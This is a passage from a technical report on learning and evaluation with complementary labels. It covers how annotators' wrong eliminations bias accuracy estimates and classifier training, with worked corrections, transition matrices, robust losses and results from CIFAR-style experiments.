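The two diagnostic systems in the earlier example show the second problem. Their uncorrected estimates were 58 percent for System X and 84 percent for System Y, which shared the doctors' blind spot. With η at 4 percent, the corrected estimate is 90 percent for System X, which is right, and 133 percent for System Y, which is clearly wrong because it is impossible. If System Y had recognised 24 of the 40 unusual heart attacks with the same overall accuracy of 80 percent, its corrected estimate would be 93 percent, which is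 plausible but still wrong. The correction also cannot fix a reversed ranking, because it applies the same increasing formula to every system. Here it widens System Y's false lead from 26 to 43 points.

### The cost of gold items

Collectors who don't know η can measure it on gold items, but small mistakes in η have large effects. For each point of error in η, the corrected accuracy moves by about

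(KA − 1) / (1 − Kη)

points. With ten options, an accuracy of 80 percent and the CLCIFAR10 error rate, this is 7/0.607, or 11.5. An audit that put η at 3.5 percent instead of 3.93 would give a corrected accuracy of 75 percent instead of 80.

With m gold items and one elimination for each, the standard error of η is √(η(1 − η)/m). The collector needs about 50,000 gold items to keep this source of error in the corrected accuracy to one point. The collector could instead score the system directly by running it on 1,600 of them and counting the correct answers. At this accuracy, an audit of ordinary gold items needs fewer true answers than direct scoring only if η is below about 0.3 percent. The LLaVA model's rate on the ten CIFAR classes, 0.24 percent, is just below that threshold.

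Most of these gold items are wasted, because the question often gives the annotator no chance to reject the true answer. The collector can save a great deal by always including it:

| Procedure with ten options | Elimination error rate (η) | Gold items, options drawn as usual | Gold items, true answer always shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a wrong option out of four | 3.93% | 50,000 | 19,000 |
| Answer yes or no, with a miss rate of 10% | 1.1% | 6,600 | 660 |

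The reduction in true answers needed is largest for yes-or-no questions, where the audit measures the miss rate directly. At 660 items, the audit needs fewer true answers than direct scoring. An annotator who notices that the answer to every audit question is "yes" would spoil the audit, so the collector should mix in ordinary questions, which need no known answer.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the Rogan-Gladen correction to language models that judge whether other models' answers are correct. The method starts with a pilot of about ten correct and ten incorrect answers, then uses the judge's error rates in the pilot to decide how many more of each kind people should check. This gives narrower confidence intervals than splitting the checks evenly.

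Lee and colleagues also compare such an audit with having people score the system directly. If the judge recognises correct and incorrect answers equally well, it must be right at least 85 percent of the time for the audit to be more precise, even with unlimited AI judgments. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was good enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

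### Reusing an audit

An audit measures the annotators, so its η can be reused across systems. An answer key can also be reused, so an audit saves labels mainly when the questions change. A developer who replaces a test set because the old questions have leaked would need another 1,600 ordinary labels for each new answer key, but could keep the η from the original audit. At that rate, the 50,000-item audit would start to save labels after about 31 new test sets. An audit may also be the only choice when nobody can answer the new questions, although the gold items would then probably be easier than those questions.

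The correction requires the annotators' error rate to stay the same, but in CLCIFAR20 it rose from 2.32 percent in the first round of labelling to 3.20 percent in the third. If someone tested a system with 80 percent accuracy on the third round's labels and corrected the result with the first round's rate, the expected accuracy estimate would be 55 percent.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI judge to decide whether two reviewers had made similar comments on a scientific paper. It measured the judge's error rates on 70 similar and 94 dissimilar pairs, then used those rates to correct results from 65,704 pairs. Some of the 65,704 pairs were between two human reviewers, but none of the pairs used to measure the error rates were. The correction therefore assumes that the same error rates apply to pairs of human reviewers, which the paper calls plausible but untested.

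Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly reuse can fail. He compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions, with Mistral Large as the judge. Gemma was actually 4.8 points better:

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
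| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so applying the same correction to both made a wrong result worse. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and not sharing the error rates if the values clearly differ. A shared correction can still be wrong when the values are similar. On mathematics questions, the models were almost equally accurate and the difference in J could have been due to chance, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind.

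Annotators who eliminate options never see the systems' answers, so η itself is the same for every system. But the systems can differ in c, their accuracy on the wrongly eliminated items, as Systems X and Y did. A collector with enough gold items can measure c for each system and use

A = estimate − η(1 − Kc),

which does not assume that the errors are unrelated to the system's answers. With 1,000 gold items and an η of 4 percent, only about 40 items would show what c is.

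### When errors depend on the true answer

A single η is not enough if annotators miss some classes more often than others or prefer to eliminate certain options. The collector then needs T, the full transition matrix. Wang and colleagues describe an estimator that uses the inverse of this matrix. For each item, it takes the entry of T⁻¹ in the row of the eliminated class and the column of the system's answer. If T is right, these entries average 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, so their overall average estimates the accuracy.

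Ishida and colleagues showed that when annotators never eliminate the correct answer and spread their eliminations evenly over the wrong ones, the inverse matrix has −(K − 2) on the diagonal and 1 everywhere else. With four options, an answer scores 1 if it differs from the eliminated option and −2 if it matches. If annotators eliminate the correct answer at a rate η that is the same for every option, every entry has 1 − Kη in its denominator, so the scores grow in magnitude without limit as η approaches 1/K, the rate expected from random elimination.

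The scores can become extreme well before that. In the invented matrix for four diagnoses given earlier, η is about 5 percent, far below the threshold of 25 percent. But for heart patients, doctors say "not lung" only 14 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent for "not heart". When a system answers "heart", the scores are:

| Elimination | Faultless, evenly spread | Invented matrix |
|---|---|---|
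| "Not heart" | −2 | −6.7 |
| "Not lung" | 1 | 5.8 |
| "Not stomach" | 1 | 0.7 |
| "Not muscle" | 1 | 0.7 |

The estimator now relies heavily on the small difference between 6 and 14 percent. If the true figures were 8 and 12 percent, a system that recognised every heart patient would score 75 percent on heart patients instead of 100.

The number of entries also grows quickly with the number of classes. Because each row adds up to 1, ten classes require estimating 90 separate probabilities, and twenty require 380. The matrix also can't correct for error rates that differ within a class. Edwards and colleagues recommend separate error rates for groups in which a test performs differently. A collector could do the same for typical and unusual heart attacks, but only after discovering the difference.

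### Bounds on the accuracy

A collector may know only an upper bound on the error rate η. Edwards and colleagues suggest trying a range of plausible rates and discarding those inconsistent with the data. If the uncorrected estimate is 52.5 percent with ten options, an η of 2 percent implies a true accuracy of 63 percent, and an η of 5 percent implies 95 percent. Above about 5.3 percent, the corrected accuracy would exceed 100 percent.

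This range still assumes that the errors are unrelated to the system's answers. Without that assumption, c can be anything from 0 to 1, and a ceiling of h on η gives

estimate − h ≤ A ≤ estimate + (K − 1)h,

with the upper limit never above 100 percent. The collector should widen both limits to allow for random error.

With a ceiling of 4 percent, System X's estimate of 58 percent puts its true accuracy between 54 and 94 percent, and System Y's estimate of 84 percent puts its true accuracy between 80 and 100 percent. These ranges include the true values, 90 percent for X and 80 percent for Y, but they overlap, so we can't tell from them which system is better. In general, we can be certain that one system is better only if the uncorrected estimates differ by more than Kh, which is 40 points here.

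Yes-or-no questions give narrower limits when there are many options. If the miss rate is at most 10 percent, the range is about 11 points wide with ten options and 10.5 with twenty.

### Adding a few ordinary labels

Yin and colleagues offer two ways to combine eliminations with ordinary labels for other items. The inverse-variance mixture averages the two accuracy estimates, giving more weight to the more precise one. The maximum-likelihood mixture is the accuracy A that makes both sets of results most likely, where each ordinary label matches the system's answer with probability A and each eliminated option differs from it with probability (A + K − 2)/(K − 1). Solving a quadratic equation gives A.

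Yin and colleagues proved that the two mixtures are nearly equivalent in large samples, and on the ten-option benchmark they differed by only 0.03 points. Both assume that annotators never rule out the correct answer, so wrong eliminations bias both. For example, a collector might have 300 ordinary labels and 2,700 eliminations, with ten options and the CLCIFAR10 error rate. If a system's true accuracy is 80 percent, the inverse-variance mixture estimates about 73 percent and the maximum-likelihood mixture about 69 percent. Adding more eliminations moves both estimates towards 52.5 percent while shrinking their reported standard errors.

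The ordinary labels can reveal the problem if the collector compares the two estimates before combining them. Dividing their difference by its standard error,

√(variance of the ordinary estimate + variance of the elimination estimate),

gives a test statistic, and a value beyond about ±2 is a warning. In this example the expected difference is 27.5 points and the standard error 4.5, so the test would almost always detect it.

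Smaller biases are much harder to detect. With four options, an η of 1 percent, 300 ordinary labels and 900 eliminations, the bias is 2.2 points and the test would detect it only about one time in ten. Detecting it four times out of five would take about 5,900 ordinary labels, enough to measure the accuracy very well on their own.

The test is also weakest for the systems that benefit most from the annotators' mistakes. With 300 ordinary labels and 2,700 eliminations, System X's two estimates would differ by about eight standard errors, but System Y's by only about 1.2. A developer who discarded every system that failed the test would discard System X, the better of the two. A failed test also doesn't identify the cause, which could be wrong eliminations, uneven choices or a difference between the two sets of items.

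A safer approach is to collect ordinary labels for a random sample of the items that already have eliminations. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) study this method, called prediction-powered inference, for AI judges in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. It measures the average gap between the judge's marks and the true ones on the sample, then subtracts that gap from the judge's average on all items. The corrected estimate is unbiased whatever the pattern of errors, and Chen and colleagues proved that in large samples it is also more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction. Lee and colleagues point out that the estimate becomes biased if the system's accuracy on the sample differs from its accuracy on the rest, so the sample must be random.

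This safety leaves little to gain from eliminations. With ten options, an accuracy of 80 percent and the CLCIFAR10 error rate, even unlimited eliminations would reduce the variance by only about 1.5 percent compared with ordinary labels alone. With four options and an η of 1 percent, the reduction is about 24 percent, so 300 ordinary labels combined with unlimited eliminations would be as precise as about 390 ordinary labels alone.

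### Choosing models with eliminations alone

A developer choosing the best of several models needs to rank them correctly but doesn't need their exact accuracies. To test how well eliminations can rank models, Wang and colleagues trained classifiers at five learning rates, which control how strongly a model adjusts to each batch of examples. They chose the best rate in three ways: by the accuracy estimate based on the inverse matrix, by how probable the observed eliminations were under the classifier's predictions, and by accuracy on an equal number of ordinary labels.

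The researchers did this for ten training methods, using both human eliminations and error-free ones generated by a computer. The table shows how many points of test accuracy a classifier lost when the learning rate was chosen using eliminations. The averages are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Photographs | Human eliminations, average loss | Largest loss | Faultless eliminations, average loss | Largest loss |
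|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, 10 classes | 2.0 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 12.3 |
| CIFAR, 20 classes | 0.9 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| MicroImageNet, 10 classes | 2.5 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 9.5 |
| MicroImageNet, 20 classes | 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 4.1 |

These figures use whichever of the two elimination-based choices did better on the test photographs, but a developer without ordinary labels could not know which one that was. Neither was consistently better, and relying on one of them could lower accuracy by much more. In the worst case, a method that reached 63.3 percent with ordinary labels reached only 41.6 percent with the second criterion, even though every elimination was valid.

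Wrong eliminations therefore cannot be the only cause. The losses on human labels may be smaller partly because those classifiers had less accuracy to lose. With 20 classes, most scored below 13 percent however the learning rate was chosen. Random error probably matters too, because Wang and colleagues set aside only a tenth of the photographs for choosing settings such as the learning rate, or about 500 for the ten MicroImageNet classes. Even if all 500 eliminations were correct, the estimate for a classifier with 30 percent accuracy would have a standard error of about 11 points, far too large to separate similar learning rates.

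Most published studies of learning from eliminations use ordinary labels to choose their settings. Wang and colleagues warn that the reported accuracies may therefore be too optimistic for anyone who has only eliminations.

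## What wrong eliminations do to a classifier in training

Training on eliminations lowers the probability that a classifier gives to each eliminated class. If the eliminated class is the true one, training lowers the probability of the correct answer, and the drop is largest on photographs the classifier already recognises. In experiments with ten classes, elimination error rates of 4 or 5 percent cut accuracy by about half.

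### The loss on a valid and a wrong elimination

The negative loss described earlier is one of the simplest ways to learn from eliminations. If p is the probability that the network gives to the eliminated class, the loss is −log(1 − p). It is zero when p is zero and rises with p.

The network computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training then moves each score in the direction that lowers the loss, with a strength given by the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with that score. The negative loss pushes the eliminated class's score down with strength p. It pushes the score of every other class up with strength

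p × (that class's probability) / (1 − p),

so the classes that already seem likely gain the most.

Suppose a ten-class network is given an image of a ship and assigns a probability of 90 percent to "ship" and 1.1 percent to each other class. The valid label "not a truck" pushes "truck" down with a strength of 0.011, and nearly all of the matching upward push goes to "ship". The wrong label "not a ship" pushes "ship" down with a strength of 0.9 and each of the nine wrong classes up with a strength of 0.1.

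| Probability of "ship" | Loss on "not a truck" | Loss on "not a ship" | Push from the wrong label relative to the valid one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.105 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.057 | 0.69 | 9 times |
| 90% | 0.011 | 2.30 | 81 times |
| 99% | 0.001 | 4.61 | 891 times |

The loss on the wrong label has no upper limit, because the logarithm of 1 − p falls towards minus infinity as p approaches 1. *Intra-Cluster Mixup* (Mai and Lin, 2026) adds a small constant inside the logarithm to keep the loss finite. The wrong label's push on the score never exceeds 1, but the push from valid labels shrinks as the network becomes confident, so the ratio between the two, (K − 1)p/(1 − p), also grows without limit.

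This lets a few errors outweigh many valid labels. With 3.93 percent wrong eliminations, as in CLCIFAR10, and 90 percent confidence in "ship", the wrong labels together push "ship" down more than three times as strongly as all the valid ones push it up. If the network cannot tell the mislabelled ships from the others and valid eliminations are evenly spread, the two forces balance when the probability of "ship" is

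1 − (K − 1)η.

That is 65 percent here, the same as the estimated accuracy of a perfect system on such labels. Each wrong class then has a probability of about 4 percent, so "ship" still comes first. By this calculation, errors should make a network less confident but not less accurate until the error rate reaches the chance threshold of 10 percent, but real networks lose accuracy at much lower error rates.

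### From error-free to human eliminations

For CLImage, Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on either the workers' eliminations or computer-generated ones that were error-free and evenly spread. The table compares three of their ten training methods. Yu and colleagues' forward correction uses the transition matrix to convert the network's predictions into predicted eliminations, then compares those with the actual ones.

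| Training method | 10 classes, error-free | 10 classes, human | 20 classes, error-free | 20 classes, human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative loss | 63.8% | 34.8% | 21.4% | 8.0% |
| Forward correction, evenly spread matrix | 64.2% | 34.8% | 21.5% | 8.0% |
| Forward correction, measured matrix | 61.3% | 38.1% | 21.5% | 20.3% |

With ordinary labels, the network reached 82.8 percent accuracy on the ten classes and 63.8 percent on the twenty. With ten classes, learning from eliminations instead lowered accuracy by about 19 points even when every label was valid, and switching to human labels lowered it by another 29. With twenty classes, the first two methods ended only 3 points above random guessing.

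The first two rows are nearly identical because forward correction with an evenly spread, error-free matrix equals the negative loss plus a constant. With that matrix, the predicted probability of eliminating a class is (1 − p)/(K − 1). Using the measured matrix, which describes the workers' habits and errors, helped a great deal with twenty classes but only slightly with ten.

All ten methods did worse on human labels in all four collections. On the ten CIFAR classes, a loss function designed to tolerate errors had the largest drop, from 59.4 to 20.2 percent.

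### Errors, habits or the photographs themselves

Human eliminations differ from computer-generated ones in three ways: a worker's choice may depend on the photograph, some choices are wrong, and workers prefer certain classes. Wang and colleagues removed these differences one at a time in the two CIFAR datasets.

The first test replaced every human label with a random one drawn from the measured transition matrix. Each class kept its error rate and its usual pattern of eliminations, but the label no longer depended on the individual photograph. Accuracy across nine methods changed by −3.5 to +1.8 points, usually falling slightly. Dependence on the photograph therefore does not explain the original drop in accuracy. But the test measured only overall accuracy, so it would not show whether a classifier had learned to misclassify a small group of photographs.

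Next they deleted a quarter, a half, three quarters and then all of the wrong eliminations. Accuracy rose with each deletion, and removing all the errors closed most of the accuracy gap with the computer-generated labels. In CLCIFAR10, removing them all meant deleting about 2,000 of 50,000 labels.

Wang and colleagues added errors to the evenly spread labels to see whether the workers' preferences also mattered. Accuracy at each error rate was almost the same as on the human labels. In a related test, they generated evenly spread eliminations with errors meant to match the workers' rate. The negative loss did only about 2 points better on these than on the real eliminations.

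The preferences made training less stable. Forward correction with the measured matrix reached 38.9 percent accuracy on the ten classes at its best point but had fallen to 28.9 percent by the end of training. With the evenly spread matrix, accuracy fell only from 36.8 to 34.1 percent. A developer needs to measure accuracy to stop at the best point, and can't do that well with eliminations alone.

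### Accuracy at rising error rates

In *CAVA*, Mai, Lin and Nguyen generated evenly spread eliminations for the ten CIFAR classes, varied the share that were wrong, and trained with the negative loss without cleaning the labels. The middle column gives the confidence at which the pushes balance, calculated from the formula above.

| Elimination error rate | Calculated confidence in the true class | Measured accuracy |
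|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 68.5% |
| 5% | 55% | 38.7% |
| 10% | 10% | 7.9% |
| 25% | 0% | 1.2% |

The same training reached about 82 percent accuracy after nearly all the errors had been removed, so an error rate of 2 percent lowered accuracy by roughly 14 points and one of 5 percent lowered it by 43. The human labels fit this pattern, with an error rate of 3.98 percent and an accuracy of 42.4 percent.

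At error rates of 2 and 5 percent, the combined pushes from the labels should still rank the true class first, so they cannot explain the loss of accuracy. The likely cause is memorisation. A large network can memorise individual photographs, including the ship labelled "not a ship", and the changes it makes to fit that label also affect its predictions for similar ships.

Wang and colleagues' results without data augmentation support this explanation. Augmentation randomly crops and flips the training photographs, which makes them harder to memorise. Without it, accuracy with the negative loss on human labels peaked at 26.5 percent, after about 50 of 300 passes through the data, and ended at 22.0 percent. On error-free labels, accuracy ended at 48.2 percent, almost exactly its peak.

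### Why accuracy falls below chance

At a 25 percent error rate, an untrained network that guessed at random would be right about eight times as often as the trained one. (An appendix to *CAVA* gives the trained network's accuracy as 5.1 percent instead of 1.2, but 5.1 percent is still below chance.) The trained network must be able to recognise ships, because otherwise it could not avoid the right answer so consistently.

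When annotators rule out the correct class more often than chance, the label "not a ship" becomes evidence for a ship, but the negative loss still treats it as evidence against one. For photographs of ships, the loss is lowest when the network gives "ship" zero probability.

Forward correction shows that the labels still contain information about the correct answer. When Mai, Lin and Nguyen gave the method the measured transition matrix, including the error rate, it reached 49.6 percent accuracy on the same kind of labels. At an error rate of 10 percent, where the labels contain no information, its accuracy was exactly 10 percent.

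More data made the reversal more complete. Mai, Lin and Nguyen expanded the training set to a million photographs by adding altered copies of the originals, gave each photograph its own elimination, and again made 25 percent of the eliminations wrong. The network's accuracy was 0.12 percent. The extra labels gave it more consistent evidence against the true class.

### How an error spreads to other photographs

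Because one elimination contains little information, some training techniques share labels between photographs. Mixup, a common one, blends two photographs and their labels in the same proportions. This works for ordinary labels, since an image that is 70 percent cat and 30 percent ship can be labeled that way. But if the cat is correctly labeled "not a ship" and the ship is correctly labeled "not a cat", the blended label wrongly rules out both of the things in the image.

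Mai and Lin measured a label error rate of 15.8 percent after blending photographs from the ten CIFAR classes with Mixup, although the original labels were all valid. Using the true answers to prevent these errors raised accuracy by 7 points, and blending only photographs of the same class added another 11 points. On a set of handwritten Japanese characters, ordinary Mixup lowered the accuracy of a classifier trained with the negative loss from 88.9 to 79.0 percent.

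A collector doesn't know the true answers, so Mai and Lin had a program group images that look alike and blended only within each group. This reduced the error rate on handwritten digits from 16.2 to 0.95 percent. The reduction was smaller for the CIFAR photographs, which are harder to sort.

Blending images only within groups prevents new errors but can spread existing ones. If a worker labels one ship "not a ship", blending it with other ships applies the wrong label to them too. Valid eliminations also spread this way and are far more common, which probably explains why the method still helped with human labels. On CLCIFAR10, training with the negative loss gave 37.6 percent accuracy without blending, 43.0 percent with ordinary Mixup and 56.6 percent with blending inside groups.

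Averaging over similar photographs helps only if most of them do not share the same error. Suppose workers often reject "ship" for small fishing boats, and the program puts those boats in one group. The wrong labels then reinforce one another, and no correctly labelled ships in the group can offset them.

### More eliminations for each photograph

Collecting more labels for each photograph also reduces the effect of scattered errors. Wang and colleagues trained with one, two or all three of the workers' eliminations, repeating each photograph once per label. With the negative loss, accuracy on the ten classes ended at 33.8 percent with one label, 40.7 percent with two and 43.4 percent with three.

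Even at its best point in training, the network with three human labels per photograph reached only 45.2 percent accuracy, compared with 63.8 percent with a single error-free label. Yet three human labels can contain more information, up to 0.24 bits at about 0.08 bits each, compared with 0.15 bits for one evenly spread, error-free elimination. The negative loss wastes much of this information because it treats every elimination as certain. The extra labels also add errors. If mistakes are independent, about 11 percent of photographs have at least one wrong elimination among their three.

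With twenty classes, more labels helped only when training stopped at the right time. As the number of labels rose from one to three, forward correction with the measured matrix improved from 20.3 to 24.2 percent in best accuracy but fell from 16.1 to 15.5 percent in final accuracy.

### How far these results carry

The size of the damage depends heavily on the training procedure. With the negative loss on the human ten-class labels, Wang and colleagues report 34.8 percent accuracy, Mai and Lin 37.6 percent, and Mai, Lin and Nguyen 42.4 percent in their main experiment and 50.7 percent in another, although all of them used a ResNet-18. A finding such as "5 percent errors halve accuracy" therefore applies to one training procedure and does not reliably predict the result of another.

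The general pattern is more dependable, because Mai, Lin and Nguyen also found it with other kinds of images. For ten types of place, such as beaches and kitchens, accuracy without cleaning was 44.7 percent at an error rate of 5 percent, 3.1 percent at 15 and 0.8 percent at 25. For twenty types of aerial scene, accuracy had already fallen to 2.8 percent at an error rate of 5 percent, which is the chance threshold for twenty types. But a computer generated these errors at random, and the images were only 32 by 32 pixels.

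With 100 classes, the usual methods fail even on error-free labels. Mai, Chiang and colleagues used LLaVA's eliminations for groups of similar photographs to raise accuracy from 6 to 46 percent with 100 classes, and from 4 to 32 percent with 200. LLaVA made almost no errors with that many classes, so these results do not show that training would still work at human error rates.

None of these experiments tested medical records, written questions or the judgments of specialists. The loss is calculated the same way for such data, since it depends only on the probabilities and the labels. How much accuracy a diagnostic model would lose depends on how easily it memorises individual cases and on whether the specialists' errors are scattered or concentrated in one kind of patient. The CIFAR experiments mostly involve scattered errors, which more data can partly average out.

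## Loss functions that tolerate wrong eliminations

The negative loss treats every elimination as certain, so a few wrong labels can outweigh many valid ones. Researchers have tried two fixes. Corrections use the transition matrix to build the error rate into the loss. Robust losses don't need the error rate, because their shape keeps the best classifier the same as long as errors are rare enough and evenly spread. On eliminations made by real people, forward correction helps if the matrix is known, but the losses designed for noisy eliminations have done much worse than the plain negative loss.

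### Forward correction

Forward correction, which Yu and colleagues introduced for eliminations with zeros on the diagonal, works just as well on paper with other numbers there. The network first gives each class y a probability p(y). The transition matrix T then converts these into the probability that an annotator eliminates class c, and the loss is

−log( sum over all classes y of p(y) × T(y, c) ).

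Take the invented matrix for four diagnoses from the beginning of this report, and a network that gives a patient a 70 percent chance of heart disease, 20 percent of lung disease and 5 percent each of the other two. The predicted probability of "not heart" is

0.70 × 0.06 + 0.20 × 0.14 + 0.05 × 0.32 + 0.05 × 0.32 = 0.102.

| Elimination | Predicted probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| "Not heart" | 10.2% | 2.28 |
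| "Not lung" | 14.2% | 1.95 |
| "Not stomach" | 37.8% | 0.97 |
| "Not muscle" | 37.8% | 0.97 |

The 0.06 on the diagonal, which allows for doctors who wrongly rule out heart disease, matters most when the network is confident. It keeps the loss on "not heart" from exceeding −log 0.06, or about 2.8. If the entry were zero, that loss would grow without limit as the predicted probability of heart disease approached 100 percent.

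Including the error rate on the matrix's diagonal also changes which prediction minimizes the loss. With ten classes and 3.93 percent evenly spread errors, the negative loss is lowest on average when the network gives a picture of a ship only a 65 percent probability of being a ship. Forward correction with the right matrix is lowest at 100 percent, because the predicted eliminations then match the real ones, including the 3.93 percent that wrongly rule out "ship".

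A matrix with the wrong diagonal brings part of the problem back. If the true error rate is η, the matrix assumes a lower rate h, and errors are evenly spread, the best confidence in the true class is

(1 − h − (K − 1)η) / (1 − Kh),

or zero if this is negative. Suppose a collector measured 2.32 percent on the first round of CLCIFAR20 labels and used it for the third round, where the rate was 3.20 percent. The best confidence would be 69 percent, compared with 39 percent for a zero diagonal. Assuming too high a rate does less harm on this calculation, as long as h stays below 1/K. Above 1/K, the correction reads "not a ship" as evidence for a ship, and the network learns to avoid the right answer.

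### Backward correction

Backward correction starts from an ordinary loss ℓ(y), such as cross-entropy, −log p(y), and uses the inverse of the matrix to work out what that loss would have been on true labels. The loss on an elimination of class c is

sum over all classes y of T⁻¹(c, y) × ℓ(y).

The 2019 method of Ishida and colleagues corrects the loss by inverting the matrix of probabilities that annotators rule out each class, given the true class. It assumes that they never rule out the correct class and rule out each wrong class equally often. If they instead rule out the correct class at a rate η, whichever class it is, and still choose evenly among the wrong ones, the inverse for K classes has (1 − η)/(1 − Kη) off the diagonal and −(K − 2 + η)/(1 − Kη) on it. With ten classes and the CLCIFAR10 error rate, these entries are 1.58 and −13.2.

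If a network gives a photograph of a ship a 90 percent probability of being a ship and 1.1 percent for each other class, its ordinary cross-entropy is 0.105. Under backward correction, its loss is about −2.5 on the valid label "not a truck" and about 63 on the wrong label "not a ship". With 3.93 percent of labels wrong, the average loss is 0.105, so the correction is exact on average. But no single label gives a loss close to 0.105, and a network trained on one label per photograph has to learn from these extreme values.

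The eliminated class enters the loss with a weight of −13.2, and its cross-entropy grows without limit as its probability falls to zero. A network can therefore push the total loss towards minus infinity by memorising which class the annotator ruled out for each photograph, without learning anything about new photographs. Ishida and colleagues proposed two remedies. One stops learning from a batch when its loss falls below zero. The other, gradient ascent, reverses the update when the loss from any eliminated class becomes negative.

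Wang and colleagues tested forward correction and backward correction with gradient ascent on all four collections of human eliminations. They gave each method either an evenly spread matrix with a zero diagonal or the matrix measured from the true answers:

| Human eliminations | Forward, even matrix | Forward, measured | Backward, even matrix | Backward, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLCIFAR10 | 34.8% | 38.1% | 34.7% | 30.2% |
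| CLCIFAR20 | 8.0% | 20.3% | 10.5% | 6.2% |
| CLMicroImageNet10 | 23.9% | 30.2% | 22.9% | 13.3% |
| CLMicroImageNet20 | 6.3% | 10.6% | 5.8% | 6.5% |

The measured matrix improved forward correction in all four collections but made backward correction worse in three of them. This is probably because backward correction inverts the matrix. Inverting an uneven matrix produces large positive and negative weights, which amplify chance variation in a limited set of labels.

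Gradient ascent limited overfitting. Without data augmentation, backward correction with the even matrix ended only 2.5 points below its best accuracy on the ten human-labelled classes, while the accuracy of forward correction with the measured matrix fell from 28.3 to 15.0 percent. Wang and colleagues reduced the overfitting of forward correction by blending the measured matrix with the even one. The loss then still reflects some of the workers' habits and errors, but more weakly, so the network cannot fit them as closely.

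In these experiments, the measured matrix came from the true answers to the whole training set, which a collector would not have. Collectors would have to estimate it from gold items, with the drawbacks described earlier, so the gains in the table are closer to an upper limit than to a typical result.

### Predicting the elimination first

In *Reduction from Complementary-Label Learning to Probability Estimates*, Lin and Lin (2022) first train a model to predict which classes an annotator would eliminate for an item. They then choose the class whose row in the transition matrix is closest to the predicted probabilities, measured by the sum of absolute differences.

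In the simplest version, the matrix plays no part in training, so a wrong one affects only the last step. Lin and Lin proved that a wrong matrix adds at most 2ε/γ to their bound on the error rate, where ε is the largest distance between a true row and the row supplied, and γ is the smallest distance between any two supplied rows. If the collector supplies a matrix that assumes error-free, evenly spread eliminations, but a share η of them is wrong, the added term is 2(K − 1)η. That is 6 percentage points with four options and a 1 percent error rate, but 71 points for CLCIFAR10. The bound is pessimistic when the errors are evenly spread, because the closest row is then still the right one for any η below 1/K, provided the model predicts the eliminations accurately.

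Lin and Lin tested this with simulated annotators who had strong habits. For each true class, three of the nine wrong classes received 75 percent of the eliminations, three received 24 percent and three received 1 percent. They then replaced 10, 20 or 50 percent of the labels with random picks, which produced error rates of 1, 2 and 5 percent. The matrix they supplied did not include these errors.

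On handwritten digits, a version that could adjust the matrix during training reached 94.4 percent accuracy when 1 percent of eliminations were wrong and 93.7 percent when 2 percent were. At 5 percent, a network with a fixed matrix reached 89.0 percent when it chose the closest row and 84.5 percent when it used forward correction's rule of picking the class with the highest p(y). A method without a neural network, which averages the eliminations of the most similar images, reached 91.9 percent. Methods that assumed annotators choose evenly among the wrong classes reached only 27 to 34 percent on these digits even without errors, so ignoring annotators' strong habits can do more harm than the errors.

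Digits are much easier to recognise than photographs, and crowdworkers' habits are milder. The results still suggest that a roughly correct matrix is useful, and that a method that averages over similar items may be less affected by scattered errors than a network that can memorise each one.

### The symmetric condition

A robust loss is meant to work without an estimate of η. This depends on the *symmetric condition*, which requires the ordinary loss, summed over all K classes, to equal the same constant C for every prediction.

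To learn from an elimination of class c, training can make the ordinary loss for that class as large as possible, which is the same as minimising −ℓ(c). Suppose the true class is y, a share η of the eliminations names it, and the rest are spread evenly over the wrong classes. The expected loss is then

−η × ℓ(y) − (1 − η)/(K − 1) × (sum of ℓ over the wrong classes).

Under the symmetric condition, the sum over the wrong classes is C − ℓ(y). Putting this in and collecting the terms gives

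(1 − Kη)/(K − 1) × ℓ(y) − (1 − η)C/(K − 1).

The last term does not depend on the network. The rest is the ordinary loss on the true class, multiplied by a number that is positive whenever η is below 1/K. In that case, with unlimited data, the classifier that does best on the noisy eliminations also does best on true labels, and finding it does not require knowing η. When η equals 1/K, the multiplier is zero and the network learns nothing from the labels. When η is above 1/K, the multiplier is negative, so the classifier that does worst on true labels has the lowest loss on the noisy eliminations.

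With ten classes, the multiplier is 0.111 when every elimination is correct and 0.067 at the CLCIFAR10 error rate. The errors don't change the target, but they weaken the pull towards it by 39 percent, and the random variation between labels remains.

*Mean absolute error* meets the condition. It adds up the differences between the network's probabilities and a perfect answer, which would give the named class 100 percent and the others zero. The named class contributes 1 − p(y), and the other classes together contribute the same amount, so

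ℓ(y) = 2(1 − p(y)).

Since the probabilities add up to 1, the sum over all classes is always 2(K − 1), or 18 with ten classes.

Cross-entropy does not meet the condition that the losses for all the classes add up to the same total whatever the network predicts. If a ten-class network gives every class 10 percent, the total is 23.0. If it gives one class 90 percent and the others 1.1 percent each, the total is 40.6. The total has no upper limit.

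Training on eliminations with mean absolute error amounts to minimising p, the probability of the eliminated class, whereas the negative loss minimises −log(1 − p). With ten classes and 90 percent confidence in the right answer, a wrong label pushes 81 times as hard as a valid one under the negative loss, and the ratio grows without limit as confidence rises. Under mean absolute error, the ratio is about 8 at that confidence and never exceeds 9 (K − 1 for K classes), so wrong labels can outweigh valid ones only if they make up more than one in ten labels.

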